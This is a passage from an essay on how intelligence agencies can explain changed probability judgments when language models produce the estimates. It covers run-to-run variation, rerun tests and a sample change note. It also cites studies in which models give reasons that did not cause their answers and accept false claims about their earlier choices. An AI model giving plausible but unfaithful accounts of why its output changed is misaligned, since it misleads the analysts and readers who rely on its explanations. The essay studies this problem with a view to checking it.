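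Several runs are essential because a single changed answer doesn't show what caused the change. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of models reading legal documents, 15 of one model's responses changed between two set-ups. Those responses came from eight items, and seven of those items also drew different responses when the researchers repeated the request unchanged.

The analyst should also alternate between the versions instead of running one set today and another next week. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed engineering problems in one round of tests and 13 of 18 in a later round. The provider may have altered the model in between, so the paper bases its conclusions about answer format on runs made at the same time.

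### Separating the model from the evidence

When a new model and new evidence arrive together, the analyst needs four sets of runs, covering each model with and without the new evidence. For example, an agency might have replaced its model overnight, so that yesterday's 60% came from the old one.

| | Old evidence | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 68% |
| New model | 50% | 58% |

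Yesterday's product put the probability of an invasion at 60%, and today's puts it at 58%. The new evidence raised the estimate by 8 points with either model, while the new model lowered it by 10 points with either folder. The evidence for an invasion has grown appreciably stronger, but the change of model offset the increase. An analyst who compared only the two products would tell her readers that the judgment was consistent, because both figures are "likely".

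The table is unusually tidy. If the new model had given 53% on the new evidence, that evidence would have added 8 points with the old model and only 3 with the new one. A simple way to divide the change is to average the two. Let $p_{me}$ be the average forecast, where $m$ is 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, and $e$ is 0 for the old evidence and 1 for the new. The effects of the evidence, $E$, and of the model, $M$, are

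$$E=\tfrac12\bigl[(p_{01}-p_{00})+(p_{11}-p_{10})\bigr],\qquad M=\tfrac12\bigl[(p_{10}-p_{00})+(p_{11}-p_{01})\bigr]$$

$E$ and $M$ always add up to the total change, $p_{11}-p_{00}$. In the untidy case, $E$ is +5.5 and $M$ is −12.5, which add up to the 7-point drop. A careful note would also mention that the two models gave the evidence different weight.

Ten runs in each cell would be enough for the tidy case. With the same 9.4-point standard deviation for both models, chance would usually move $E$ or $M$ by less than 6 points. But it could move the difference between the two models' responses to the evidence by about 12 points. Ten runs therefore could not confirm that the gap between responses of 8 and 3 points is more than chance.

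This calculation shows how much changing the model affected the estimate, but not which model is more accurate. If the new model has the better record on resolved questions, 50% may have been the better reading of the old evidence, and the estimate in yesterday's product may have been too high. The method also requires that the old model still be in service and its prompt unchanged.

### What reruns cannot show

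The test can mislead when documents overlap. Suppose two reports in today's folder both describe the cancelled leave. When the analyst removes either one, the forecast stays at 68% because the model still has the other. She might conclude that neither mattered, although removing both would take the forecast back to 60%. She could make the opposite mistake when two documents raise the forecast only in combination, such as an agent's report and a note confirming that he is reliable. Removing either could undo the whole rise, so the two effects would add up to twice the actual change.

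She could test every combination of the new reports, but ten reports have 1,024 combinations. If the evidence ledger's notes identify reports with a common source, she can remove each group as a unit, which makes the testing manageable.

Removing a document also doesn't show what in it affected the model. The leave report might have raised the forecast because of the fact it contains or because of its alarming tone. Replacing it with a calmer report of the same fact would help to tell these apart. The test also doesn't show that the revision was right, because a model may faithfully explain that a document changed its forecast even though the document is worthless and the new forecast is bad.

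A claim that the model reasoned differently is harder to test because there is no document to remove. Hao and colleagues' method can partly test it in open models. The analyst could insert Tuesday's argument about fuel at the start of the model's reasoning in some runs and leave it out of others. If the forecasts average 50% with the argument and 60% without it, the argument lowers the forecast on average. The argument may still have come up on Tuesday by chance. Reruns can measure how often it comes up on its own, but they cannot explain why it came up in one run if that was chance.

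### A rubric for honest updates

Some developers now train forecasting agents on the quality of their reasoning as well as on results. Chai and colleagues had a language model that did not know the outcome grade each stage of their agent's research on 15 criteria. One criterion requires the direction and size of a change in the forecast to be proportional to genuinely new evidence. Otherwise the agent must justify its forecast "without pretending an update occurred".

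The scoring instructions fit ICD 203 well. An agent can earn the full two points for leaving a forecast unchanged when no relevant information has arrived. It can also earn them for a change based on recalculating or re-examining a source, so different reasoning can justify a change as well as new information. An unsupported or contradictory change earns zero. The penalty is mild, since losing both points lowers the score by one-fifteenth of the maximum, whereas inventing a fact replaces the whole score with −1.

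The grader sees only what the agent wrote and the search results it received. If an agent changed its forecast by chance and then found a proportionate reason in those results, it would get full marks. The rubric is therefore a useful test of whether the stated reasons would justify the change, but not of whether they caused it. The two agents trained with the rubric became more accurate, and the better one's Brier score on prediction-market questions improved from 0.162 to 0.147. Chai and colleagues did not test whether that agent's explanations had become more faithful.

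An example from Chai and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell whether a stated reason is the real one. An agent put the chance that Airbnb's stock would reach $188 in a certain week at 98%, after finding a recent price above that. It then noticed that only prices after the market's creation counted, and also looked up a market price that favoured "no". Its forecast fell to 58% and eventually to 45%. Chai and colleagues attribute the revision to a closer reading of the rules, which was a good reason to revise. But the market price could have produced some of the drop, and only a rerun without it would show how much.

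Agencies can't rely on outcomes to expose bad reasoning. Chai and colleagues checked 150 research records from advanced agents forecasting 30 live prediction-market questions, and manually confirmed errors such as overstated evidence and unsupported changes in probability. When their reasoning was flawed, the agents picked the correct outcome about as often as when no errors were detected.

The conclusion that outcomes cannot reveal errors in the process is stronger than a sample of this size supports. If half the records had errors and about 70% of forecasts were right, a difference in accuracy of 15 percentage points between records with and without errors could have been due to chance. Repeated forecasts on the same 30 questions make the comparison even less precise. The measure is also coarse, because a reckless 95% and a careful 60% both count as correct if the event happens. The practical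 point still holds for a single change note, since an invasion by State A would not show that the analyst gave the true reason for raising her estimate.

### Human analysts rationalise too

People may be no better than models at giving the real reasons for their judgments. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) summarises an experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned its position, and they explained their choices by citing differences that did not exist.

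In Wu's own experiment, 50 people chose the better of two AI-written responses. In 200 trials, the page where they had to justify their choice showed the response they had rejected. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and many defended the rejected response in detail. Neither study involved intelligence analysts, who have colleagues and editors to question them and often spend weeks on a judgment. Still, analysts' change notes probably sometimes give reasons that aren't the real ones.

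Wu then calmly told 15 language models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. However, most could see their earlier reasoning in the conversation, and some relied on it to reject the claim. When the earlier turn contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. A model asked to explain a change from last month's "60%" without seeing last month's reasoning could be in a similar position.

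It also matters whose judgment the model is told it is explaining. Kumaran and colleagues found that the tendency to stick with a visible earlier answer disappeared when they attributed that answer to another model. An analyst who wants an even-handed comparison might therefore present the old forecast as someone else's.

A better defence of imperfect explanations is that readers can check them. If a change note cites a satellite image taken after the last product, a reader with access can confirm that the image exists, is new and bears on an invasion. The image can then be a good reason for the judgment even if the model's account of how it reached that judgment is false. The analyst might examine the image and decide that it would have led her to the same figure, which would make the reason her own. She would have to be careful, since she has already seen the model's figure and may be rationalising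 it.

But readers can check only the reasons they receive. In the two-by-two example, a note that cited the leave report would pass every check, because the report is real, new and relevant, but readers would not learn from it that a change of model had taken 10 points off the estimate. The agency could discover this by running the model a few dozen times. It could not run the same test on a human analyst, since nobody can make her forget a report and judge the question afresh.

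## Applying the standard inside an intelligence agency

The analyst might run a model sixty times and write three drafts before she publishes one judgment about State A. ICD 203 has analysts compare a judgment only with previously published analysis, so on a plain reading none of those runs or drafts needs a change note.

### Runs, drafts and products

Applying the standard to every run would help readers judge how much chance affected a published figure, which they can't do without knowing the results of the other runs. But writing a change note for every run would make no sense in practice. With the scatter assumed earlier, two runs land in different probability bands 47% of the time, so thirty consecutive runs would call for about 14 change notes, with no real change to explain.

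The case for explaining changes between drafts is stronger, because people change drafts for reasons. If a supervisor pushes the estimate down between the second draft and the third, comparing the drafts may reveal it even when the published note does not. But analysts who had to justify every draft would probably stop writing down tentative views.

Applying the standard only to products protects the reader, who has to reconcile the product he received in May with the one he receives in June. But it also lets an analyst publish whichever of many runs she likes. The agency can close this gap by recording every run and draft while requiring change notes only for products.

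### When readers question the system directly

That solution assumes there is a finished product, which some practitioners want to eliminate. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, by a team building commercial intelligence programmes, proposes replacing the finished assessment with a searchable log of judgments that analysts update continuously. Customers would query the log through a chat system whenever they liked. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, likewise describes collection, analysis and dissemination happening at the same time.

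If the chat system runs a model again for each question, two officials who ask about State A on the same afternoon could easily get differently worded answers. Neither would see a change note, because neither answer replaced the other. The standard would then have to cover every answer that reaches a reader.

A better design would store one current judgment and let the chat system only retrieve it. Each new version of the stored judgment would count as a product, with its own change note. The commercial team's proposal is close to this design, since its analysts supply the judgments and the system keeps each one as they made it. The team gives a good reason for not leaving judgment to models: a model's account of its own reasoning isn't a reliable record of why it reached a conclusion. But the proposal doesn't discuss variation between runs. A chat system that paraphrased a stored "likely"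 as "very likely" would reintroduce that variation, so the software should copy the probability and its term exactly.

Readers would also check the judgment at different times. If it goes from 60% to 45% and then to 62%, an official who last saw 60% needs to know that the figure has hardly moved but its basis has changed. An official who last saw 45% needs an explanation for the 17-point rise. The system would have to record which version each reader last saw and compare the current judgment with it. If a reader asks something that no stored judgment covers, the system should label any estimate as unreviewed model output and log it.

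### What officials and practitioners have proposed

The most detailed proposal for updating the directive is *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), by a US government analyst who spent a year at Harvard's Belfer Center. McMahon worked out what an AI tool would have to do to meet two of the nine tradecraft standards, separating evidence from judgment and considering alternatives. He picked these two because they suited simple tests.

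Two of his requirements come close to addressing changed judgments. Under "replicability", an analyst must be able to open the documents a tool cites and recreate its findings. Under "consistent but updated", the tool's assumptions must stay the same throughout a project unless new information challenges them. In his example, a tool has processed reports that a suspect drove through red lights, and it should revise its findings when a later report establishes that somebody else was driving. He doesn't say what an analyst should do when the tool revises its findings without a later report. He lists the seventh standard but doesn't examine it.

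McMahon would also add a paragraph to the directive's objectivity standard requiring analysts who use generative AI to "rely on their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The rule is sensible, but it wouldn't catch run-to-run variation, because a competent analyst can explain a 50% estimate as fluently as a 60% one. He also wants tools to follow principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, one of which is that an explanation must correctly reflect how the system produced its output. Judging by the experiments with planted hints, many language models would not meet that principle.

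The 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief would extend the standards to cover AI data inputs, prompt tracing and the reasons for selecting a model. It does not address changed judgments or differences between runs. Still, an analyst with these records could at least see that someone had edited the prompt or replaced the model since the last product.

The intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing has put the problem more directly in an open research question. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* notes that identical inputs can produce different outputs and that nobody would trust a human analyst who behaved that way. The question is how to verify objectivity, political independence and traceability to sources. It doesn't mention the standard on changed judgments, which unexplained variation most obviously breaks.

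Two CIA veterans also discuss the issue in Intel at the Edge's podcast *Is AI Actually Useful for Intelligence Analysis?*, where the chapter on "the repeatability problem" lasts less than 90 seconds.

Three 2026 articles in *Studies in Intelligence* address working methods more broadly. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier argues for new investments and policies to keep the agencies from becoming obsolete. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin describes intelligence as policymakers delegating their senses and sense-making to a service. Policymakers who have delegated that much cannot tell when a figure came from an unusual run, so the agency has to catch it. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson argues that platforms that reward speed gradually make restraint harder to sustain. If he is right, an analyst on a deadline will tend to accept the first plausible run unless the software performs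 the others for her.

### Allied standards

A published allied rule as specific as the American one is hard to find. Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) leads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts, according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation. PHIA's *Common Analytical Standards* (2025) call for assessments to be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable and relevant. "Auditable" is closest to the seventh standard because it requires full references, which a reader could use to see which sources are new, but not why the judgment changed. British organisations may expand on the common standards, so some could have internal rules on changed judgments.

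British analysts may also feel some pressure to use AI. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* warns that choosing not to use it risks breaching the principle of comprehensive coverage.

Some allied organisations borrow the American standards. The *Government Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standard Report* (2020) describes parts of the Five Eyes partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and some private companies introducing annual reviews that check earlier products against ICD 203.

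### Rerunning until the answer is welcome

None of these proposals limits how many times an analyst may run a model. Suppose a senior official would be relieved to hear that the chance of invasion is no better than even. The model's average is 60%, but about 30% of single runs come out below 55%. If the analyst reruns it up to five times and stops when she gets such an answer, her chance of success is

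$$1-0.7^5\approx 83\%$$

With ten tries it is 97%. If she always makes five runs and keeps the lowest, her figure will average about 49%.

The analyst may not intend to deceive anyone. She checks the settings and tries again only when an answer looks wrong. The prompt, folder and answer in the file will then all be genuine, and an inspector will find nothing false.

Averaging makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. An average of ten runs falls below 55% only about 5% of the time, but someone who tries five batches of ten will get at least one such average about 21% of the time. Rewording the prompt or reordering the folder gives them more tries and can also shift the average itself.

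The remedy is to set the number of runs before starting, keep all of them and report the spread of their results. The software should do the logging, because an analyst who can delete a run will sometimes feel she has a good reason to. Some exceptions are harmless if they are logged. For example, she can replace a run that crashed. If she finds a duplicate report in the folder after seeing the results, she should correct the folder, repeat the whole batch and keep both sets of runs.

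She may also add runs when the spread is wide, under a rule she wrote down beforehand. Deciding whether to continue based on whether she likes the average would bias it, but deciding based only on the spread doesn't if the forecasts roughly follow a normal distribution.

### From question to change note

A workable procedure could look like this.

1. Look up the last published judgment on the question and copy its wording, probability and date.
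2. Read the new evidence and write down a personal estimate before seeing any model's answer.
3. Log the prompt, model version, order of documents, number of runs and method of combining them. Also log the smallest change that would matter to readers.
4. Save the folder behind the last product and today's folder. Give both today's date and the fact that no invasion has happened.
5. Run the current model on each folder the planned number of times, alternating between them.
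6. If the agency has replaced the model since the last product, run the old model on both folders too.
7. If the new evidence moved the average by more than chance would, use the rerun test to find out which reports were responsible.
8. Read those reports and the runs that disagreed most with the average. Decide on the judgment, and record the reason for any departure from the model's figure.
9. Write the change note and have a colleague check it against the log.

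The analyst's personal estimate in step 2 gives McMahon's "independent judgment" some practical meaning, because without it neither she nor anyone else could tell whether she agreed with the model or deferred to it.

Step 6 works only while the old model is available, which may not be long. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic's products a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out. The company brought a legal challenge. In April, according to Defense One, CIA deputy director Ellis said the agency wanted to spread its work across several vendors. That would make it less dependent on any one vendor, but it would also mean changing models more often. An agency should run control tests on every question it still follows as soon as it learns that it will lose a model.

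If the old model is no longer available, the analyst can give the new one the original folder and date, then compare its average with the average on file. This comparison is reasonable for a product that is three weeks old, but if the product is two years old, the new model may have learned in training what happened next.

### A sample note

Suppose the agency made thirty runs and published "likely" (60%) on 1 May, then replaced its model before the analyst returned to the question on 22 May. She makes thirty runs for each combination, all using the 22 May date.

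| | Evidence from 1 May | Evidence from 22 May |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 45% | 58% |
| New model | 39% | 52% |

The old model's estimate on the old evidence has fallen from 60% to 45% because three quiet weeks have passed. The new evidence raises the estimate by 13 points with either model, and switching to the new model lowers it by 6. With thirty runs for each combination of model and evidence, chance would usually move either effect by less than 4 points.

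The change of model decides the published word, since 58% is "likely" and 52% is a "roughly even chance". A new model is neither new information nor, by itself, different reasoning that the analyst can state. The agency needs some ground for preferring its figure, such as a better record on questions that have resolved. Suppose it has one, and the analyst agrees with the lower estimate after reading the evidence. Her note might read:

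> On 1 May we judged that State A's army was likely (60%) to enter State B by 30 June. We now judge the chance to be roughly even (52%). Three weeks have passed without an attack, which lowers our estimate by about 15 points. New reporting raises it by about 13. State A's brigades stayed at the border after their announced exercise was due to end on 20 May, and a report that reached us on 22 May indicates that the brigade short of fuel is not one of them. The remaining fall of about 6 points comes from replacing the AI model that supports this estimate with one that has been more accurate on past questions. With the earlier model our estimate would have been 58%, and we would still have written "likely". Thirty runs of the new model on the current evidence gave answers from 34% to 70%. We have moderate confidence in this judgment.

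The confidence level has its own sentence, as the directive requires. A policymaker who distrusts the new model can ignore its 6 points and still use the rest. The note is too long for the main text of a short product, but it could go in a text box. *ATS 7*, pangearesearch's essay on the seventh standard, reports that the CIA's analytic directorate recommended using one to explain a major shift.

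Most notes would be much shorter. If thirty runs on Monday's folder and thirty on Tuesday's both average about 60%, the analyst can write that her judgment is consistent with the earlier product and leave out the stray result of 50%.

A published figure that came from one unrepresentative run is awkward to correct. An honest note would read, "Our estimate of 60% rested on a single run of an AI model. Repeated runs on the same evidence average 52%, and we have no new information." Agencies would not want to publish such a note, which is a good reason never to publish a figure from a single run.

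### Costs, and the danger to dissent

The sample note took 120 runs, plus those for the rerun test. Ye and colleagues recorded a price of $5.85 for a GPT-5.5 forecast with search, so 120 runs at that price would cost about $700. Runs on a fixed folder should be cheaper, since the model doesn't search. The expense is trivial for a judgment about war, but it would add up for hundreds of minor judgments a week. The computing probably costs less than the analyst's time, and less than keeping old models in service on classified networks.

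Daily crisis reports can't wait for all nine steps. Their writers could use a small fixed batch each day and save the full procedure for days when the probability band changes or the estimate moves by more than a set amount. If the batch is too small, chance alone will keep triggering the full procedure.

Analysts might also treat the procedure as paperwork. The Cipher Brief already warns that tradecraft could become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise", and nine more steps would increase that risk. Software could do most of the logging and rerunning, leaving analysts the parts that need thought.

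A more serious objection is that enforced consistency suppresses dissent. An average can hide the one run with the best argument, as in Murphy's WorldAtlas forecasts. If several agencies adopted the same model and prompt, they would also tend to agree, and readers might mistake one model's output for several independent judgments. Analysts have to write a justification only when they depart from the model's figure, and over time that extra work would encourage them to accept it.

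The objection is strong against procedures that keep only the average, but weaker against those that keep every run, because a dissenting analyst can then look for support in individual runs. Agencies could remove the uneven burden by requiring a written reason for accepting the model's figure as well as for rejecting it. They could also deliberately use different models. The procedure should specify how an analyst calculates and reports the model's estimate, and leave her free to disagree with it.

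### Can anyone grade compliance?

A colleague has to check the change note, and inspectors may grade it later. The best evidence on whether people can do this consistently comes from *Better Together*, in which Marcoci and colleagues had 15 raters assess 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The raters were humanities researchers experienced in marking essays. They used a rubric adapted from the one ODNI's evaluators use, and trained together for two hours before grading alone.

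The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than between the graders.

| Raters averaged | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

The researchers followed a convention under which reliability values below 0.40 are poor and those above 0.75 are excellent. Dropping one vague criterion, the item on visual information, raised the reliability for three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters.

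The study left out the criterion on changed judgments because the invented problems had no earlier products to compare with. It therefore provides no direct evidence on whether people can grade a change note. Grading one may well be harder, since the rater has to read two products and understand what happened between them.

Training seems to help graders agree, though the evidence is weaker than it first appears. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman had untrained students grade 27 reports, and the correlation for three raters was 0.29. Other students spent 45 minutes agreeing on how to grade a practice report before grading separately, and their correlation was 0.61. But the researchers had chosen the second set of reports because the first group disagreed about them most, so some improvement was likely even without training. The students who graded a given report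 had also practised together, and may have learned one another's habits more than the rubric. The main comparison used only ten reports, and the margin of error runs from below zero to 0.89. This experiment also omitted the criterion on changed judgments.

ODNI's evaluation process should reduce these problems. According to Marcoci and colleagues, two evaluators grade each product independently and discuss their scores, and a third checks the result.

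The CIA's planned AI coworkers will compare drafts with the tradecraft standards, so models will soon do some of this grading. A model can grade a product fifteen times for very little money, but fifteen runs of one model aren't equivalent to fifteen human graders, because the runs share the model's misreadings of the rubric. They could agree almost perfectly and still be wrong. Even for human graders, *Better Together* leaves open whether consistent scores capture the true quality of the reasoning.

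Its raters also complained of "box-ticking", because the rubric gave reports credit for having the right headings. Change notes are especially vulnerable to this, because a grader who sees only the note can't tell a plausible reason from the true one.

Graders, human or AI, therefore need the log. Ordinary software can check whether the cited report exists, whether it arrived after the last product and whether the analyst completed the planned runs. A model might then compare the note with the rerun results, and at least three people could judge whether the reason is adequate. Before relying on a model for this comparison, the agency should test it on notes about changes whose real causes are known, including some notes with a false reason inserted, and count how many of the false reasons it catches.

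The model grader needs a fixed number of runs too. If it passes a weak note 30% of the time, an analyst who submits the same note up to five times has an 83% chance of getting it passed.
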